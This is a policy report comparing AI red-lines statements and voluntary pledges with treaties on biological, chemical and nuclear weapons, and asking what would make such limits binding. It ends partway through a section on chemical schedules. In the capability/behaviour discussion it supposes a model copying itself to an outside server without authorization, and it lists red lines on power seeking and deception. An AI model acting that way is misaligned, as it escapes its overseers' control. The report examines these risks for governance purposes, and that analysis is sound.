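# AI red lines statements and treaty prohibitions compared

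## The statements, the treaties and the question between them

In AI policy, a red line is a limit that its proposers want nobody ever to cross. It can apply to what an AI system does or to what people do with one. Since 2023, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups have published several statements proposing red lines. Two of these statements matter most here. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing signed a list of five red lines. In September 2025, a much larger group of public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

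Both groups used arms control as their model. The Beijing signatories recalled the cooperation between scientists and governments that "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. The organisers of the Global Call cite the bans on biological and chemical weapons as evidence that rival states can agree on limits of this kind. But those bans are treaty prohibitions, which states accepted in written agreements that bind them under international law. A statement by scientists is not legally binding. A company or government that endorses one makes at most a political commitment, meaning a public promise with no legal obligation. Can anyone enforce a red line that scientists publish? If not, what would governments have to add to make it an enforceable commitment?

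### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between leading AI researchers from China and the West. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants recommended red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination" of an AI system and all its copies. They did not specify where any of the lines should be drawn.

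The second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, filled that gap. The hosts were the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The scientists spent the first day on technical and regulatory questions and ended it with a consensus statement. On the second day they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI developer 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' own account, and it is weak evidence of government support because it names no official and reports no promise.

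AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories. They included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and some British government officials also signed. Concordia was more surprised to see Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, neither of whom had voiced major concerns about the most advanced AI before. It also pointed out that the statement has no binding requirements, so signing did not commit the two companies to any concrete safety measure.

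IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes red lines "as an international coordination mechanism." Its five red lines cover autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with developing weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. The statement describes them as a "non-exhaustive list" on which later dialogues would build.

Under the roadmap that follows the list, governments should register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or compute (the processing used to train or run a system). Countries should get access to global markets only if their domestic rules pass an international audit, and developers should have to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. The automatic shutdown that the scientists had wanted at Ditchley Park does not reappear.

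Nearly all of this is advice to governments, and no government officially signed any of it. AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, lists the IDAIS statement as "enacted" on 11 March 2024, but nothing was enacted that day; two dozen people agreed on what they would like states and companies to do.

The later dialogues focused more on enforcement than on new red lines. In Venice in September 2024, participants discussed enforcement mechanisms for the Beijing list, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. FAR.AI's overview of the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, records that participants in Shanghai in July 2025 called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The fifth meeting, held in London in 2026, more than two years after the Beijing meeting,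 concentrated on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories urged states to commit to coordinated prevention.

### The Global Call

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025, at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. Three organisations ran the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell founded. The launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. The individuals included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state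 or ministers.

The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations, according to the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. One signatory, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to run the agency that implements the ban on chemical weapons. Others include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic, who both signed as individuals. Neither company is on the list of organisations, though the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is.

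The Call is four short paragraphs long and makes one demand, that governments reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and that the lines be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". In the questions and answers on the same site, the organisers suggest more modest steps for that date. States could begin work on a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could issue a joint statement that opens talks on a binding treaty. Opening talks is much less than reaching an agreement with robust enforcement. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year.

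The organisers did not choose the lines either. They write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and they leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. They give ten examples, including handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, systems that pass themselves off as human, and systems that replicate without permission. Leaving the list open probably made it easier to get economists, novelists, former presidents and AI researchers to support one text. It also means that a government could accept the whole Call without accepting any particular prohibition. The Beijing signatories did name their prohibitions, but they set no date for governments to adopt them.

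### Four treaties

This report compares the AI red lines statements with four agreements on weapons of mass destruction. A state party is a state that has consented to the obligations of a treaty in force.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, commits the states that join it never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it has 189 states parties, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

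The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, prohibits developing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. It also requires countries to destroy any they have, according to the American nonprofit NTI. The convention has 193 members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the five states it recognises as having them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that other members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* puts the NPT's membership at 191 states, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal is still in legal dispute according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

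The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. It is not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports.

### The parts of a working prohibition

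The organisers of the Global Call want any future treaty to rest on a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it. Judging by the weapons treaties, it would need slightly more than these three parts.

A prohibition must bind some party. The BWC binds each state that has joined it, and Article IV requires that state to prevent the activities the treaty prohibits anywhere on its territory or under its control. The treaty therefore reaches laboratories and companies through their governments.

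The prohibition also needs a defined object, so that two people inspecting the same fermenter can agree on whether the ban covers it. It needs a limit too, the point at which the ban starts to apply. In the CTBT the limit is zero, since any nuclear explosion is a breach. Where an activity also has innocent forms, drafters often have to set the limit at a quantity or a level of performance. For AI, this would be a threshold on some measurement.

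The parties then need a way to gain confidence that the others are keeping the agreement, which arms controllers call verification. Inspections under the NPT are one form of it. Finally, breaking the rule must have a consequence, even if the other parties can only file a complaint. A BWC member that suspects another of a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

These parts depend on one another in roughly that order. Inspectors can only check a limit that has been set, and setting a limit requires defining what it covers. Autonomous replication, for example, means an AI system copying itself to other computers and running there without human authorization. The red line against it might bind the company that trained the model, the customer who runs it or the state where the server stands. Someone would have to decide whether a scheduled backup is a copy, and how often a model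 must succeed in a test before it counts as able to replicate. Inspectors would need the right to look inside the company, and someone else would need the power to act on what they found. The red line against helping people develop weapons raises the same issues, with the added difficulty that a weapon maker and a biology student would ask an AI system many of the same questions.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site written in support of the Global Call, names precise definitions and compliance as the two core challenges. It describes replication as relatively easy to define, because copying involves identifiable actions, and power seeking as hard to define. The post also asks whether developers can prove that today's large language models will stay behind a given line, and answers that "probably they cannot". Better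 drafting would not solve this problem, because the difficulty lies in verifying compliance.

A treaty can have all of these parts and still not be law. The CTBT has a defined object and a limit of zero, and its organisation already operates a worldwide network of monitoring stations. By September 2025, 178 states had ratified it, according to a declaration that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, but it remains out of force. Even a well-written prohibition needs the consent of states, and the states whose consent matters most may be the ones that hold out.

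### Capability, behaviour and use

A ban on AI can apply to a system's capability, its behaviour or its use. Capability is what a system can do. If a model copies itself to a second computer when testers instruct it to, it has the capability to replicate, even if it has never done so outside the test. Behaviour is what a system actually does, as when a model assigned a routine programming job copies itself to an outside server without authorization. Use is what people do with a system, such as asking a model for help in turning a pathogen into a weapon.

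The choice between banning a capability, a behaviour or a use determines what evidence an enforcer needs and whom the enforcer pursues. A developer can look for a capability before release through an evaluation, a structured test of what a system can do or tends to do. Behaviour is harder to rule out in advance, because a system may act differently once deployed than it did in testing. A ban on use applies to the user, whom ordinary criminal law can already prosecute, but often only after the harm has occurred.

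Governments faced a similar choice with biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only their use. Half a century later, the BWC banned their development, production and stockpiling, so a state could be in breach long before it harmed anyone. A red line on capability would similarly prohibit dangerous AI at an early stage, but it would also prohibit systems that would never misbehave.

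The red lines statements do not keep capabilities, behaviours and uses separate. Some of the Beijing lines concern what a system is able to do, while the one on power seeking concerns what it does. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sort their examples into uses and behaviours only, and they explain behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which describes capability. The post on the OECD site has the same two groups but treats a behaviour as an action the system must never take, even when instructed to, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

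The difference matters for a model that has the knowledge to help with such a weapon but reliably refuses to. This model complies with the red line as the OECD post reads it, but violates the organisers' wording if that is taken literally. Developers train their commercial models to refuse in this way, so they would need to know which reading applies to tell whether a model was legal to release.

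## Who is bound by a red lines statement

A developer who knew the correct reading of a red line would still have to find out whether the line obliges anyone to do anything. Lawyers ask much the same questions of any text, whether two dozen scientists wrote it or two hundred governments did:

1. Who are the parties, and are at least two of them states?
2. Did the people who signed have the power to bind those states?
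3. Do the verbs create duties, or do they express hopes?
4. How does a state give its consent, and has it done so?
5. Has any country taken the text into its own law?

The last question matters even for a text that is far from being a treaty, because any parliament can copy a list of red lines written by scientists into a statute.

### When a text is a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969, contains the main rules governing treaties. The United States and India are not parties, but both recognise parts of it as binding, according to doc.surf's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*.

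The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A treaty can therefore be called a declaration, a memorandum or even minutes. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha, and Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to make a binding agreement. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled in 1994 that the minutes were a treaty because they listed commitments both governments had accepted.

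Companies cannot be parties to a treaty in this sense. In 1952 the same court considered an oil concession that Iran's government had granted to a British company. Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty because it had settled a dispute between the two governments. The court held that it was only a contract between a state and a foreign corporation. A document signed by a president and an AI company would not be a treaty either.

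Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their state by virtue of their office. Anyone else generally needs written authority from their government. The novelists and former presidents who signed the Global Call therefore had no power to commit their countries. Nor did the British officials who signed in Beijing, unless their government had authorised them or later confirmed what they did.

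Drafters use "undertake" or "shall" to create a duty, and "should", "recognise" or "encourage" to avoid creating one. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, "undertake" never to develop biological weapons.

A state can consent to be bound by a treaty just by signing it, if the parties agree to that. Arms control treaties usually also require ratification, a formal confirmation that often follows a vote in parliament. Between signing and ratifying, a state must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry it out.

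Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, a rule lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). A government cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach. The rule binds only states that are parties to a treaty in force, so a company that drops a voluntary pledge does not violate the rule.

### How France bound itself by speaking

A state can also bind itself without a treaty, which may matter for AI because leaders talk about AI far more often than they negotiate over it.

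In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Australia and New Zealand sued it at the ICJ in May 1973. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and sent nobody to the hearings. In 1974, however, the French president and his ministers announced several times in public that France would stop atmospheric testing after that year's series. They did so in a communiqué, at press conferences and in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

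In *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the ICJ held that these statements by French leaders bound France. It reasoned that declarations by a single state "may have the effect of creating legal obligations" if the state intends to be bound. The judges inferred France's intention from the leaders' words and the circumstances in which they spoke. The statements were binding even though some were oral and Australia had neither accepted them nor offered anything in return. The judges cautioned that a court should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action.

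Since France now had to stop, the court found nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether the tests had been legal. *Word Made Law*, a comment on the case by the international lawyer Thomas Franck, argues that the judges chose to avoid that question, and that France might well have ignored a ruling against the tests. The case is a slightly odd precedent because the court enforced a promise that France had already decided to keep.

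Later cases narrowed the effect of the 1974 judgment. When France resumed testing underground in 1995, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the matter. The court refused because the judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. In 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, a panel of the court declined to treat a remark by Mali's president to a journalist as binding, reasoning that the two countries could easily have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. The same objection would apply to most AI declarations, since governments that spend weeks drafting a summit text could have drafted a treaty instead.

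An AI declaration would bind a state only if someone with the power to commit the state made it publicly, in specific terms about what that state will do, and in words that show an intention to be bound. If a president told the General Assembly, "My country undertakes never to let an AI system order the launch of a nuclear weapon," the statement would arguably bind that country. A call for others to act would not, and AI declarations consist mostly of such calls. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than twenty countries called in September 2026 for stronger human supervision of advanced AI. That call alone did not oblige any of those countries to provide such supervision.

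Autonomous replication is harder to cover with a unilateral promise, because private companies train most of the models that might do it. A president cannot promise on behalf of a model or its developer, but could promise that the state will forbid companies on its territory to release a model that copies itself to outside computers without authorization. Article IV of the BWC similarly requires each state to prohibit the development of biological weapons on its territory.

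Even then, another state might have no court in which to sue. The ICJ can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. France withdrew its general acceptance in January 1974, while the Nuclear Tests cases were pending. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a general acceptance today.

### Eight AI texts

The table applies the five questions to the two red lines statements and six other texts that campaigners, companies or governments cite as progress towards limits on AI. "Politically" means through a political commitment only.

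| Text | Who made it | Main verbs | How states consented | Domestic law | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | 24 scientists, executives and officials | Recommends limits to governments | They did not | None | Nobody |
| Global Call, September 2025 | More than 300 people and 90 organisations | "Urge" governments to agree | They did not | None | Nobody |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Companies "commit", voluntarily | No state is a party | California now requires large developers to publish similar policies | Companies, politically |
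| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Two presidents | "Affirmed the need" for human control | Through each side's public account of a meeting | Left to each state | Both states, politically |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, November 2021 | 193 member states | "Should" | Adoption by UNESCO's General Conference, with no ratification | Left to each state | Members, politically, with a legal duty to report on follow-up |
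| Council of Europe AI convention, opened for signature September 2024 | States and the European Union | "Shall" | Ratification or an equivalent step | Parties must adopt measures to carry it out | Each party, once it is in force for that party |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The US president and six companies | Companies "are committed" | Only one state signed | None yet; signatories say codifying it "may make sense" | Companies, politically |
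| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies, on the Dutch list | "Commit" and "recognise", with qualifiers | Signature, with no step towards ratification | Depends on national standards | States and companies, politically |

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* overstates two of these precedents. One of its example red lines forbids handing nuclear launch authority, or critical command decisions, to an AI system, which it calls "a principle already agreed upon by the US and China". The agreement dates from a meeting in Lima in November 2024, after which both governments reported that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

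This was a change in China's position. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, 60 of the roughly 100 countries had endorsed a non-binding blueprint that included human control of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that China did not endorse it. The Lima statement also has some of the features the Nuclear Tests judges looked for, since both presidents could bind their states, they made the statement public, and it concerned a decision that each controls. But the presidents affirmed the need for human control without promising to maintain it, so a court reading the words narrowly, as the judges in 1974 advised, would probably find no legal obligation. The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the wider command decisions in the campaign's version.

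The second precedent is a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, which the organisers describe as "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states". Members adopted the text as a recommendation, which states that AI systems "should not" serve those purposes. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit a recommendation to their national authorities and report on what they did with it, but not to follow it. The United States was not a member at the time, having left at the end of 2018. The European Union has since banned some forms of social scoring in its AI Act, which, unlike the recommendation, is binding on companies operating there.

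Of the eight texts, only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the EU, and it opened the convention to others as well. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council members. It contains no red line, and the closest provision requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. It also leaves out national defence and lets each party choose how to deal with risks from private companies. A government could comply fully and still have no rule against autonomous replication or against a model that helps someone make a weapon.

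The White House Accord has more specific content and less legal force. Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (some reports name its AI business, xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is to have four layers of control: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so the accord is relevant to the red line on weapons assistance. But companies are to monitor for the danger and fix what they find, and the accord does not name a result that must never occur.

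Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the one-page document states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump has the power to bind the United States, but no other state signed, and only the companies made promises. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

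### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty government leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on a declaration about advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the same six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The declaration is still open to new endorsements, according to the same source.

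A day later, the Dutch government published a list that differed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It names only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. It is unclear whether Sakana AI withdrew or was left off by mistake. The Dutch page is the better guide to which states signed because it is official and later.

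The wording differs too. All three governments' versions list matters on which the signatories want "tangible and immediate results". The Dutch page and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification, which arms controllers would look for first, but the Canadian page does not. Treaty negotiators avoid such confusion by certifying one text as authentic and naming a depositary, an official who keeps the original and records who has joined. The Paris signatories seem not to have needed either, which suggests that they were not trying to make law.

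Qualifiers weaken some of the strict-sounding promises, most clearly the one on outside testing. Developers will support evaluation by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". No one outside the developer has the job of deciding what is appropriate. A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could argue that refusing is consistent with its existing practice.

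Signatories also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The promise therefore adds little to the law in countries with demanding rules, and requires nothing in countries that have none. On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of stronger reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which a government could do just by holding a meeting.

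Two commitments are firmer. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. Developers will build mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment bears directly on autonomous replication, but it covers only operations "within their control". It would therefore stop applying once a model had crossed the red line by copying itself to a stranger's server. It could still help if staff noticed an attempt and stopped the model in time.

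The declaration treats the red line on weapons assistance only as a priority. The signatories want a common framework for evaluating models, with "particular focus" on misuse that includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not say how much help a model may give before its developer must withhold it. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the three organisations behind the Global Call, said that the declaration lacks teeth. The wording supports this criticism. A lawyer applying the five questions would find that the parties include states and that their leaders had the power to bind them, but would find little sign that the leaders meant to do so.

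### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

Such texts can still be useful. Diplomats often defend them as quicker to agree than treaties and, unlike treaties, open to companies. A public promise also gives critics a standard by which to judge whoever made it. The Seoul commitments are a good test of this defence, because they came with a deadline.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, government leaders adopted *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it they "affirm our common dedication" to international cooperation on AI, which requires little of anyone. The companies' separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more demanding, and are the closest companies have come to promising red lines of their own. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, its own policy linking dangerous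 capabilities to safeguards, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold.

By March 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve companies with published frameworks, out of the twenty that had promised one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge did not prompt those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 all published in the first ten days of February 2025, as the deadline arrived, and that timing is hard to explain without the pledge.

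xAI had only a draft framework by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date and published it in August 2025. Zhipu AI was not among METR's twelve, although its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement and the company had signed the Seoul commitments. It later signed the Global Call under its new name, Z.ai. None of these three signatures gave anyone a legal right to demand a framework from the company.

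Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the promise to check. The companies had also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, and whether Google did so was disputed. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. No body could rule on the dispute, and the parliamentarians could do little beyond writing an open letter.

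The central promise, not to build or release a model with intolerable risks, is even harder to assess. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them, so when it releases a model, an outsider cannot tell whether it stayed below its thresholds or changed them. The record supports a modest version of the diplomats' defence, since the pledge got several companies to produce a document by a certain date. There is much less evidence that it stopped any of them from doing something they wanted to do.

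Domestic law now covers part of the pledge. In the United States, regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, as the Federal Trade Commission has done with privacy policies. California went further in September 2025 with a law that requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to a million dollars per violation. Those developers now have a legal duty much like the promise made in Seoul, though each still sets its own thresholds.

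## How treaties define what they prohibit

California's law leaves developers to decide much of what it covers. The drafters of weapons treaties could not let each government decide what counts as a weapon, so they had to define it in the text. They have banned things by purpose, by name and quantity, by the event they cause, or by a design feature. Many treaties combine these methods. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, bans by purpose but uses lists to decide which factories inspectors visit.

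### Banning a purpose

The BWC and the CWC both rely on a general purpose criterion, a definition that bans an item according to its intended purpose, whatever the item is. They do so because an outright ban on substances such as anthrax bacteria and chlorine would do more harm than good. Anthrax bacteria live in soil, and vaccine makers have to grow them. Chlorine gas killed soldiers at Ypres in 1915, but waterworks use chlorine to make drinking water safe.

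Article I of the BWC bans microbes, other biological agents and toxins of any origin in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, as vaccines do, and protective work includes testing masks and detectors. Article II of the CWC treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The amount must also be consistent with that purpose.

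This technique lets a ban cover scientific developments that its drafters did not foresee. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, NTI, 2025) argues that the BWC needs no new definition for gene editing or AI-designed pathogens. Someone who used either to make a weapon would still be using a biological agent for a hostile purpose.

The drawback is that a breach depends on intent. Both treaties soften this by using quantity, which an inspector can measure, as evidence of intent. A hospital can explain a few milligrams of ricin, a poison from castor beans, as cancer research, but a government could not explain a tonne that way. Quantity is not much help when the stock is small, or when its owner could grow a large one in a few weeks.

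Governments also disagree about what a treaty's wording covers. Bijl and colleagues recall that Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping a crop-eating insect, *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. Denmark and the Netherlands held that the BWC does not cover insects, so the parties could not agree that the alleged act would have breached the treaty. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, sees the same problem with modern laboratories and asks when automated fermentation or high-throughput gene editing stops being peaceful research and becomes preparation for a weapon. The BWC clearly prohibits finished weapons but gives little guidance on the work that leads up to them.

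### Why the Soviet programme was so hard to prove

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and ratified it in 1975. At about the same time, it was expanding the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. It built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

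No reasonable reading of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention allows the Soviet biological weapons program, so the definition was broad enough to cover it. But other governments had to show what the work was for, and the Soviet authorities had a peaceful explanation for nearly everything outsiders could see.

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible for years. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that military work had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

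The best evidence of purpose came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British officials visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, which their hosts said were for vaccines and defence. Such equipment can also serve a weapons programme, so the visitors left more suspicious but without proof.

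The wording of the BWC did contribute to the failure in one respect. Article I lets a state keep dangerous agents for protective purposes and sets no maximum amount. A laboratory testing a vaccine against inhaled anthrax needs anthrax, a way to spray it and staff who know how to handle it, all of which a weapons programme also needs. The article also bans "development" without mentioning research or defining where research becomes development. A fixed ceiling for defensive work would have made the larger Soviet stocks illegal whatever their stated purpose, but someone would still have needed access to measure them, and the BWC has no inspectors.

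Bijl and colleagues propose to get round the problem of intent by judging how a laboratory behaves. Assessors would score each facility on four indicators:

- **Technical risk**, such as holding a dangerous agent without a good reason or without proper containment.
- **Executive oversight**, including whether a biosafety committee and senior scientists supervise the work.
- **Negligence**, such as missing safety plans or a failure to vet staff.
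- **Transparency**, which a laboratory lacks if it hides its protocols or refuses audits.

Each score runs from one (good practice) to four (signs of deliberate misuse or dangerous carelessness), and the average gives the facility's tier. A fourth-tier rating could justify a formal investigation. Governments would find a tier easier to accept than a verdict of guilty or innocent, according to the proposal.

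Averaging the scores is a weakness of the framework. A facility that scored four for technical risk and one on everything else would average 1.75 and rank better than an honest but badly run laboratory that scored two throughout. A competent state programme could have excellent safety committees and paperwork. The transparency score would be most likely to expose such a programme, but a government could dispute that score by claiming commercial or military secrecy. The framework could still help inspectors choose where to look first, though that falls short of proving intent.

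### Listing chemicals and quantities

A factory manager needs more than a definition based on hostile purpose to run a chemical plant, so the CWC adds three schedules that list chemicals and families of chemicals. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An unlisted poison is still a chemical weapon if someone intends to kill with it. The schedules determine which chemicals governments must report and which sites inspectors may routinely visit.

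The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by danger and commercial use. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin and VX, which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics.

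| Schedule | When a site must report | When inspectors may routinely visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any production, except at small research and medical laboratories | Any declared production facility |
| 2 | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| 3 | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |

Only Schedule 1 caps the amount a state may hold. The *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, part of the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total and to use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work. A research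 or medical laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare anything.

The figures for the other schedules only trigger duties to report and to accept inspection. The *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* sets the lowest thresholds, 1 kg for reporting and 10 kg for inspection, for chemicals marked with an asterisk. A company that makes 11 kg of such a chemical has not broken the rules, but it should expect an inspection. For Schedule 3, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site gives the inspection threshold as 200 tonnes.

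The drafters evidently knew that their lists would have gaps, since they also let inspectors visit some plants that make no scheduled chemical. According to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms, a plant can qualify if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, because it could switch to making weapons.

### Adding Novichok agents to the list

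When the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, its most serious gap was that Schedule 1 left out Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the negotiations, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new weapon that others might want.

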